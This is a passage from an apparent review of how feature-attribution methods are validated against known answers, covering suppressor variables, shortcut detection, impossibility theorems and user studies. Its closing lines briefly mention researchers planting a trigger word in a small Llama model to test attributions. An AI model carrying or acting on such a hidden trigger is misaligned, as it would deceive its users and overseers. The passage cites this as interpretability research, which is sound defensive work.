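A language model adds a further difficulty because it produces its answer one token at a time and reads each token it has written before choosing the next. The same word is first an output and then an input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning here until the user specifies five things:

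- the score to explain, such as a probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed
- which output the explanation is for
- how the model generates that output
- which features can receive attribution

Nguyen calls this specification an attribution contract. The main example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it generates "noir", its input includes both the English sentence and "Le chien est".

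If the user asks what helped the model predict the next word, "Le chien est" is a cause and should be able to receive attribution. If the user asks which English word led to "noir", the French words stay in the input but can't receive attribution, and most of it should go to "black". To explain the whole translation, the user adds up the log-probabilities of its words, each given the prompt and the words before it, and divides the attribution for the total among the words of the prompt.

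The last two questions differ because a word in the prompt can matter to the whole response without mattering to its last word. With "Le chien est" already in place, removing "dog" from the prompt may hardly affect the probability of "noir". But it should make "chien" much less likely, which lowers the score of the whole translation.

Confusing these questions can lead a developer to look for the wrong fault. Suppose a model makes up a fact in a summary, and most of the attribution goes to words it wrote just before. The developer would be wrong to conclude that the source document played no part, because the calculation divided the attribution between the document and the model's own words. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

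Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (general instructions) 10%, and the chat-format markers the remaining 36%. Holding the generated words fixed also changed which words of the prompt ranked highest. The rankings with and without the generated words held fixed had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, a little over half of their top five tokens.

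A removal test should therefore remove only the features that can receive attribution and measure the change in the score being explained. For a whole response, this means recalculating the probability of the original text. If the tester removes "black" and lets the model write a new sentence, the result shows what the model would have written without that word, not how much the word affected the probability of the original text.

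In a matching test for the next word, integrated gradients beat random orderings on 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Beating random orderings is a low standard, but it shows that the rankings contain some information about the model.

Even a fully specified contract doesn't determine how features should be removed. If an answer mentions Paris twice, the model may be able to predict the second mention from either the prompt or the first mention. Removing only one of these sources would then change the prediction little, as in a + b − ab, so removing them one at a time would give almost no credit to either.

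## Should the right answer describe the network or the data it learned from?

In removal tests and hand-set networks, a feature is relevant if the network relies on it. In 2020 Hugh Chen and colleagues called attributions that meet this standard "true to the model", and the benchmarks of Matuszek and colleagues and of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same standard. Haufe and colleagues argue that this standard isn't enough for what people usually want to do with attributions. A doctor checking whether a diagnosis rests on signs of disease, or a scientist looking for genes linked to an illness, needs features that are related to the outcome itself.

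They therefore ask for the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero score always means that the feature is statistically associated with the label:

score of xⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. The property requires every feature with a nonzero score to be associated with the target, meaning not independent of it. An associated feature may still score zero, so a method that gives every feature zero also has the property. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

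The two standards give different answers for suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In the earlier example, age was a suppressor that the network used to correct a blood pressure reading. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case with sex as the suppressor, where the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women but the disease is equally common in both.

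### Two features that share noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features and a label y, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability:

x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. Let their variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation 0.8. Only x₁ contains the label, and guessing from x₂ alone would be right half the time. But x₂ does help to estimate the noise in x₁. The best estimate of n₁ is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × x₂, or about 1.01x₂, and the best classifier subtracts it from x₁. Scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1, the classifier is

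f = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂

The classifier outputs 1 if f is positive and −1 otherwise. The suppressor has a larger weight than x₁, and with other variances and correlations its weight can be more than twice as large.

Suppose y = 1, n₁ = −1.2 and n₂ = −1, so x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1. Judged by x₁ alone, this example would land in the wrong class. The classifier computes −0.14 + 0.71 = 0.57 and gets it right. These are the scores for this example, with a baseline of zero where a method needs one:

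| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Shapley values, unknown feature filled in independently | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Shapley values, unknown feature filled in from the known one | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Covariance with the output | 0.91 | 0 |

The network is linear, so its gradient is its weights. LIME fits a linear model to this function, so its scores are also roughly proportional to the weights. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its baseline, so x₂ scores zero only if it equals its baseline.

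The fourth row is less obvious, because this version of Shapley values does take the correlation into account. Adding x₂ first leaves the expected output at zero, as it should for a feature that carries no information about the label. But adding x₂ after x₁ raises the expected output from −0.16 to 0.57. The average change over the two orders is 0.37.

The last row comes from Pattern, a method that measures how each feature varies with the output across the data. For x₂, this is 0.70 times its covariance with x₁ (0.506) minus 0.71 times its own variance (0.5), which is zero. Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that ignore the suppressor, all of which use the correlations in the data as well as the network.

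### Why removing the suppressor lowers accuracy

With both features, the classifier is right 97% of the time. Setting x₂ to zero leaves it with only x₁ and lowers its accuracy to 87%. Shuffling the values of x₂ among the examples, another common test, lowers accuracy to 81%, because the classifier then subtracts another example's noise.

A removal test would therefore rate an attribution that highlights x₂ as faithful. Haufe and colleagues see this as a fault that removal tests share with the methods they are used to evaluate. It is a fault if the right answer should describe the data, but the test is correct if the question is what the network relies on, because changing x₂ changes the output.

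Even that depends on how x₂ changes. In a simpler example from the same paper, x₁ = y − x₂, and the network adds the two features to recover y exactly. If x₂ rises by 1 in the world and y doesn't change, x₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same. If a tester raises x₂ by 1 in the input and leaves x₁ alone, the output rises by 1. Haufe and colleagues say such examples call into question what it means for a network to "use" a feature. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and an attribution score doesn't show which result it reflects.

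### What an auditor needs to know

Suppose x₂ is a protected attribute, such as sex. An auditor who sees its weight of −0.71 would naturally want it deleted, but deleting it would make the classifier's output depend on x₂. With x₂ included, the output is statistically independent of it, because subtracting 1.01x₂ removes exactly the part of x₁ that varies with x₂. Without x₂, the classifier has to rely on x₁, which has a correlation of 0.53 with x₂. Haufe and colleagues raise the same possibility for hiring, where a network may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other features.

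The auditor still has good reasons to want x₂ on the list. If the sensor that measures x₂ breaks and always reports zero, accuracy drops by ten percentage points. If the network is used at a hospital where the noise in the two features is unrelated, its accuracy falls to 81%, below the 87% of a classifier that never used x₂. An attribution showing only x₁ would hide the cause of both failures. And a patient whose sex is recorded incorrectly may get a different diagnosis, although sex has no bearing on who has the disease.

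Haufe and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that a developer may want to find every feature the network uses and drop the others, while a regulator or a doctor needs to know what role a feature plays in the data. They think no single explanation can answer all of these questions.

The same attribution can therefore pass one test and do badly on the other. These are the F1 scores of two attributions from the example, using the formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to their colour-counting network:

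| Attribution | Key: what the network relies on (x₁ and x₂) | Key: what is associated with the label (x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Covariance with the output | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The standards can also disagree in the opposite direction. If f = x₁ and x₂ is correlated with x₁, then x₂ is associated with the label although f ignores it. The statistical association property allows a method to highlight x₂, while a tester who asks what f relies on would count that as an error.

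### Benchmarks with suppressors built in

Wilming and colleagues turned the two-feature example into images of 8 by 8 pixels. A pattern that depends on the class covers the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, whose strength varies at random, covers the upper left and upper right corners. A linear classifier can use the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left, but the answer key marks only the two left corners, because only their pixels are associated with the class.

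They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect AUROC. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation had moderate scores, and LIME levelled off at about 0.6. Some methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

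The classifiers were linear, so anyone can read their weights. A method that highlighted the upper right corner was describing the classifier correctly when the weights there were large. The low scores are good evidence that a scientist shouldn't read these maps as a list of pixels related to the class, but not that the methods misdescribe the classifier.

PatternNet, one of the best methods, works backwards through the network like the gradient but replaces each unit's weights with covariances. Its maps for individual images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suggest that these maps mostly reflect the training data as a whole. Such maps can still do well when the informative pixels are the same in every image.

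XAI-TRIS, the benchmark that Clark and colleagues built from T-shapes and L-shapes, extends the test to networks that aren't linear. It has four tasks:

- a T in one place or an L in another, added to the background
- the same shapes, multiplied into the background
- a T or an L at a random position and rotation
- both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, where the class depends on whether they match

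The background in each task is independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors, because it gives a pixel just outside a shape nearly the same noise as one just inside it. For each of the twelve combinations of task and background, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels and trained up to three kinds of network.

The networks seem to have used the smoothed noise. In the first task, a linear classifier was right 100% of the time with smoothed noise and 89.7% with independent noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images. Most attribution methods scored worse against the key in the smoothed images. With smoothed noise, the Laplace edge detector beat nearly all of them on the third and fourth tasks.

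Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. It was clearest when the shapes moved, but in that task they had also made the shapes fainter in the smoothed images, lowering the signal's share of the mixture from 0.575 to 0.375, so the weaker signal may explain part of the drop. PatternNet did best when both shapes were always present in fixed places and worse when they moved, as one would expect of a method that mostly reproduces the average pattern.

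### When no feature is informative alone

The matching task shows a problem with the statistical association property. A T is brighter than the background in half the images of each class and darker in the other half, so no pixel in it helps predict the class on its own. Taken literally, the property would require every pixel to score zero, even though the two shapes together determine the class.

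Clark and colleagues mark both shapes as relevant, which is surely right. Their wording allows this because they also accept features associated with the label "by construction". But they are wrong to add that, for this task, their answer key is equivalent to the earlier definition, which tests features one at a time.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge the problem. They give the example of a label that is the product of two independent features, y = x₁x₂. If both features are −1 or 1 at random, neither alone is associated with y, but together they determine it. (The paper uses 0 and 1, for which each feature alone does carry information about y.) They conclude that a complete method has to consider features in combination. This is hard to do without again attributing importance to suppressors, since a suppressor also becomes useful only in combination with another feature.

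### Methods designed to ignore suppressors

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduce PatternLocal, which adapts Pattern to a single prediction:

1. Fit a linear model to the network around the input, as LIME does.
2. Apply this linear model to the training data, giving more weight to examples close to the input.
3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a constant that keeps the result stable.

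They use the linear model's output in the last step because an explanation based on the true label would describe the task instead of the network.

Their example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. An ideal network computes

f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, the gradient is 3 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −2 for x₃, so the suppressor ranks above one of the signals by magnitude. Gjølbye and colleagues derive PatternLocal scores in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0.

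However, the derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, and giving more weight to nearby examples changes those covariances. If s₁, s₂ and d all have a variance of 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 4 : 2 : −1. As the curve narrows, the ratio approaches the gradient's, 3 : 1 : −2. PatternLocal therefore removes the suppressor completely only if it uses a wide neighbourhood, where a linear model may describe the network poorly.

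On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the shapes had to match or could move, except that the edge detectors did as well or better on moving shapes on smoothed noise. But Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width of the neighbourhood and other settings by comparing maps with the answer key on a separate set of images, which isn't possible for an ordinary network. They tuned the other methods the same way, but several had no settings to adjust.

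The results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. PatternLocal and LIME each put about 3% of their attribution on the lesions, compared with 4% for the Laplace filter and 11% for integrated gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the image patches that scored above 0.9, PatternLocal's attribution lay closest to the lesions. They consider this comparison more realistic because people tend to look at the strongest regions, but the ranking of the methods therefore depends on the cut-off.

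Martin and Haufe take a different approach, which requires knowing what causes what. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrates eaten in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 15%. Given a reading of 135, it is about 66% if the patient ate 60 grams and 7% if the patient ate 80, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That is correct as a description of the prediction, but a reader could easily conclude that eating more carbohydrates protects against the disease.

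Their method, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. Ordinary Shapley values compare predictions given the observed values of those features. cc-Shapley compares what would happen if someone set them from outside:

importance of xⱼ given S = E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

E is the expected value, S is a group of other features, and do(S) means setting those features by intervention. The method then averages over all groups, using the same weights as Shapley values. If a doctor fixed the patient's glucose with a drip, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast would then carry no information about the disease, so its cc-Shapley value is zero, while glucose keeps a positive value.

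For the product x₁x₂, cc-Shapley credits both features. This is sensible, but it violates the statistical association property, because neither feature on its own is associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the cc-Shapley paper, call that property necessary. To serve as a general test, the property would have to cover combinations of features.

Calculating cc-Shapley also requires a causal diagram, which is easy to draw for an example about breakfast but not for the pixels of a photograph. Its formula includes the label Y but not the network, so the quantity it defines is the same for two networks trained on the same data, even if they rely on different features.

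### Watermarks that stand out anyway

In a well-known case from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation on a network that distinguished horses from cars. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on one class, and many people took this as proof that such maps reveal shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

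They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They trained 25 networks on each version. Those trained on the first version had an AUROC for telling cats from dogs of 0.92 on similar data but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so they had clearly learned to rely on the watermark. The networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both kinds of test data.

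Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to test images and divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. For all five attribution methods and all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% or 3% when the researchers compared the first two kinds of network.

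For the networks that had never seen a watermark, all the extra attribution on the watermark is an error if the right answer describes the data, because the watermark is irrelevant there. If the right answer describes the network, some of that attribution may be accurate. These networks did slightly worse when half the test images had a watermark (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark must have affected some of their outputs.

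The first two kinds of network had nearly the same maps, even though one kind depended on the watermark for its decisions and the other hardly did. This result is harder to excuse under either standard. However, Clark and colleagues used the absolute values of the scores, which may have hidden the difference. If four watermark pixels score 0.5 each, the watermark adds 2 to the output. If two score 0.5 and two score −0.5, it adds nothing. The average absolute value is 0.5 in both cases. Adding the signed scores might have separated the two kinds of network, at least for a method that satisfies completeness.

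Part of the effect comes from how software stores colours. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the numbers reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures were the same, and the networks trained on them were just as accurate. But two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less attribution than it received without the watermark, and integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. This is unsurprising for integrated gradients because, with a baseline of zero, its formula multiplies by the pixel's value, so the same bright pixel is multiplied by 0.9 in the original version and by 0.1 in the reversed one.

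## What does a score allow one to conclude about an ordinary network?

Most networks with a known answer are small, artificial or trained on altered data. Someone who wants to explain an ordinary network has to decide what a method's scores on those networks imply for the ordinary one.

Zhang and colleagues express part of the answer as a definition. For a class of networks F and a pass mark γ, a method is faithful for the class if

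M(f) ≥ γ for every network f in F

where M(f) measures how well the method's attributions match the correct ones on f. They use F1 for M and 0.5 for γ. A single network in the class with a score below γ refutes the claim, whereas proving it would require testing every network in the class. Passing on the colour-counting network therefore proves nothing about any other network.

A low score refutes the claim that a method works on a whole class of networks only if the answer key is right and the tested network belongs to that class. Zhang and colleagues built their colour counter from 17 conventional layers with a total of 675,033 weights, about half as many as the small standard network ResNet-8. That makes it a convolutional network, but most users care about a narrower class, the networks that training produces from real data. A method could fail on the colour counter and still work on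 every network in that narrower class.

Passing on many networks is good evidence about the class only if those networks are a fair sample of it. If a method passed on 100 networks drawn at random from the class, we could be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3% of the class, since a higher failure rate would make 100 passes very unlikely. But benchmark designers choose networks because they have known answers, so this calculation doesn't apply to benchmark networks.

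### From simple cases to ordinary ones

Zhang and colleagues ask how a method that is unfaithful in a controlled environment could be reliable on ordinary networks. It could be if the cause of its failure is rare in those networks. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, for example, had a large error on a network with hand-set weights and almost none on trained ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran their methods on VGG-16, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and saw similar behaviour, such as maps that changed with the baseline. This shows that sensitivity to the baseline carries over, but they could only compare the maps by eye.

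Kim and colleagues treat their scores on letters and boxes as a rough upper limit for harder cases, because scores were lower with more complicated backgrounds. The limit would hold in general only if no difference between the simple case and the ordinary one raised the score.

Some differences between the test and an ordinary network raise the score. A constant map would put 2.4% of its attribution in the test's large box, which covers 2.4% of the image, but 40% in an object that fills 40% of a photograph. A method could therefore score higher on the photograph while revealing less about the network. Training can also make a network easier to explain. For example, integrated gradients had a smaller error on trained networks than on the hand-set cancellation unit.

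| Result on a simple network | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The method fails | It isn't faithful for the whole class | The answer key is right and the network belongs to the class |
| The method fails | It is unreliable on ordinary networks | The cause of the failure is common in ordinary networks |
| The method gets a certain score | It will do no better on ordinary networks | No difference between the networks or their inputs raises the score |
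| The method passes | It works on ordinary networks | Ordinary networks have no other property that makes the method fail |

Researchers can sometimes check an ordinary network for a known cause of failure, such as the identical activations that led to PGExplainer's errors, but ruling out every other possible cause is much harder.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has named

In the tests so far, the tester knew which feature to look for, but a user checking whether a network relies on a shortcut often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

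Each network's reliance on its artefact was verified by adding the artefact to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the affected class. A network counted as relying on the artefact if it then switched to that class more than 85% of the time. A clean network had to switch less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

The study compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. It treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays.

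| Maps compared | Artefact | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network and correct answer, artefact present | Tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Relying network and correct answer, artefact present | Blur | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Relying and clean networks, artefact absent | Tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Relying and clean networks, artefact absent | Blur | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
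| Relying and clean networks, artefact present | Tag | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Relying and clean networks, artefact present | Blur | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The correct answer here is a map that highlights only the artefact. All three methods matched it moderately or well for the tag but poorly for the blur. The blur result is less certain because the appendix also lists 0.70, 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

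A user who doesn't know about the tag may only look at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then give no sign of the problem. The two kinds of network had very similar maps for guided backpropagation. Their gradient maps were not very similar, but a difference is useful only if the user can tell what it means. To interpret the 0.37, the user would also need to know how similar the maps of two clean networks are, since networks trained from different random weights can have different maps.

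Clean networks also produced false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to these networks' inputs, the maps' similarity to a map highlighting only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. For the gradient on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76 for clean networks and 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag, so someone using this measure to find the network that relied on the tag would pick the wrong one.

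They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for classifiers that relied on an artefact was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible artefacts. The maps may have made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The median fell to 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV. Unlike a feature attribution method, TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, so the user has to think of the concept first.

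Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using feature attributions to confirm a suspicion about a visible artefact. The user should choose images that contain the artefact and compute attributions for the class it is thought to indicate.

### A computer program that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds using explanations of 70 networks of each kind. The explainer divergence score is its accuracy on explanations of the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 0.5.

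With integrated gradients, the scores on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, were 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for noise. On 3dshapes, another dataset of simple shapes, they were between 0.99 and 1.00. The classifier succeeded on 3dshapes even with images that had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. A person could see no obvious sign of the problem in the maps for those images.

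The two studies don't contradict each other, because Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the maps contain any information about the artefact, while Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would notice it. Cardozo and colleagues describe their artefacts as unknown, but their classifier had learned from 70 networks that relied on the artefact it was supposed to detect, and an auditor who could train such networks would already know what to look for.

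A high score doesn't show that the maps explain the networks correctly either. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal maps for the stripe on dSprites. For stripeless images from the unaffected class, these maps highlighted the shape for both kinds of network, so the classifier could only guess and scored 0.49. With real integrated gradients maps of such images, it scored 0.69. Some of the extra information may be accurate, since the absence of a stripe can also be evidence. But the classifier may also have learned to recognise some other side effect of training on altered images.

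They do raise a serious objection to SSIM. In their experiment, ideal maps scored 1.000 for similarity to the correct answer, and pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity below 0.001 between two random images, so SSIM seems to depend heavily on how the maps are prepared. This makes it hard to know how much of the similarity in the false alarms comes from the tag and how much from the rest of the image. The ratings in the user study don't depend on SSIM.

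### One score, three kinds of behaviour

A user may also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem affects a group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds to changes in one feature near the current input, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's chance of approval.

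The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole network.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It further assumes that the class of networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large enough ReLU networks easily satisfy the second assumption when the behaviour of interest is piecewise linear.

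An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be x = 2 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user asks about values between 1.5 and 2.5. Each function below is 0 at the baseline and linear from there to x = 1.5.

| Function between 1.5 and 2.5 | Output at 2 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 − x | 1 | 1 | output falls |

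With only one feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(2) − f(0), which is 1 in every row. The score can also be 0 even though raising x raises the output, as happens if f(x) is x − 1 near the input but 1 at the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many features, because a network may depend on only one of them.

Suppose the user has to decide from the score whether the output rises or falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the lowest probabilities of deciding correctly over all the networks where it falls and all those where it rises. The theorem states that

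specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The functions x − 1 and 3 − x have the same score, so any rule based only on the score answers "falls" with the same probability p for both. Since the first function rises and the second falls, the rule is correct with probability 1 − p for the first and p for the second, which adds up to 1. A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0.

"No better than random guessing" therefore describes the worst case. A rule could be right for 99% of the networks people use and still have no better guarantee than random guessing. The theorem, like a failure on a hand-set network, disproves a claim about a whole class. We need other evidence to find out how often the problem occurs.

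Bilodeau and colleagues show that for the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time when a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline is suitable. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect and which features had large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method did about as well as guessing on the images.

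The result for images provides little evidence about heat maps as people usually read them, because each feature was a single pixel. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still show which region matters.

The theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong. In the example, a score of 1 correctly gives the change from the baseline, and a removal test with the same baseline would confirm it. Using that score to answer a question about small changes near the input is a mistake. The gradient answers that question correctly if the changes are small enough, but it can fail for larger ones.

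### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach for questions like these: change the feature and run the network. Suppose the output can change at a rate of at most L, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. An output that has moved by ε can't return to its starting value immediately, so a random query has a fair chance of noticing the change. With n random queries, the chance of detecting it is

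sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the output never changes, the test never gives a false alarm. For L = 1, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, ten queries detect the change 89% of the time and twenty detect it 99% of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1% change in the output with more than 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 queries. Their calculation also requires an upper limit on how quickly the output can change, which may be hard to find for a large network.

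Adebayo and colleagues verified the network's reliance on the tag directly, by adding the tag and counting how often the network switched class. Anyone who suspects a tag can do the same, and the count is easier to interpret than a heat map. An attribution map's advantage would be to suggest which feature to test, but their participants got the least help with that.

### The untrained network as a control

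*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that researchers studying neural networks should run a similar control by applying the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and checking whether they still get a convincing explanation.

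For a test against a known answer, the control could work like this:

1. Score the trained network's attributions against the mask.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Score their attributions in the same way.
4. Add 1 to the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and divide by B + 1.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a score at least this good if training made no difference. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This control can reveal a problem that comparisons with random maps miss, because a network's architecture alone may produce maps that follow the outlines of objects.

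A method that fails the control, because its scores match the mask just as well on untrained networks, may still be faithful. An untrained network also computes a function, and if its random weights happened to give 3a − 2b + 0c, then 3, −4 and 0 would be correct scores for a = 1 and b = 2. But the tester can't treat that method's good match with the mask as evidence of what a trained network learned.

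The paper calls this control a low bar. A trained network differs from an untrained one in many ways, so getting a different map from each doesn't show that the explanation is right. The paper suggests stricter controls, such as partly trained networks or networks with only one block of weights randomised. The clean networks of Adebayo and colleagues are an even stricter control for shortcuts, because they were trained for the same task as the networks that rely on the artefact but don't rely on it themselves. But creating such a pair requires knowing the artefact.

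Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, partly because a network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the output. Even complete access to the network's weights therefore doesn't guarantee a single correct answer to score explanations against. One paper recommends that researchers state exactly which questions an explanation should answer and, if several answer them equally well, report all of them.

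### Do higher scores mean more useful maps?

An explanation may be worth having if it helps people make better decisions. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, then decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images with the same label. One of the heat maps came from a salient-object detector, which finds the most prominent object without using the classifier.

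The table shows the participants' average accuracy on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the network.

| Shown in addition to the confidence | General photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

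For general photographs, the similar images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM or the object detector did. For dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either the similar images or extremal perturbation (called ExPerturb in the colour-counting test) than with the confidence alone. Grad-CAM did about as well as the detector, so there is no sign that information about the classifier made Grad-CAM's maps more useful.

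Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three common scores, including the pointing game and IoU, which measure how well a map matches a box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on general photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. Maps that located the object well were therefore little or no better at helping people decide than maps that located it poorly.

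This is good evidence against using box-based scores to predict usefulness, but it has limits. The correlations compare photographs within one method, and two methods are too few to test whether higher-scoring methods help people more. The correlations also cover only photographs that the network classified correctly, so they don't show whether a better map would help people catch mistakes. And agreement with an annotator's box measures plausibility, so the result doesn't show whether scores from planted features or hand-set networks would predict usefulness better.

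There is reason to doubt that they would for this task, because the same parts of a photograph can lead a network to the right label or the wrong one, as with the false alarms on chest X-rays. Even a faithful map may therefore not reveal a mistake. A map that is useless for checking labels might still help a developer find a shortcut the network relies on, but the ratings that Adebayo and colleagues collected give only modest support for this.

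### Evidence from large language models

Researchers rarely test attributions for language models against a known answer. One exception is the work of Lee and colleagues, who planted a trigger word in a small Llama model. Tests on larger models mostly involve removing parts of the text.

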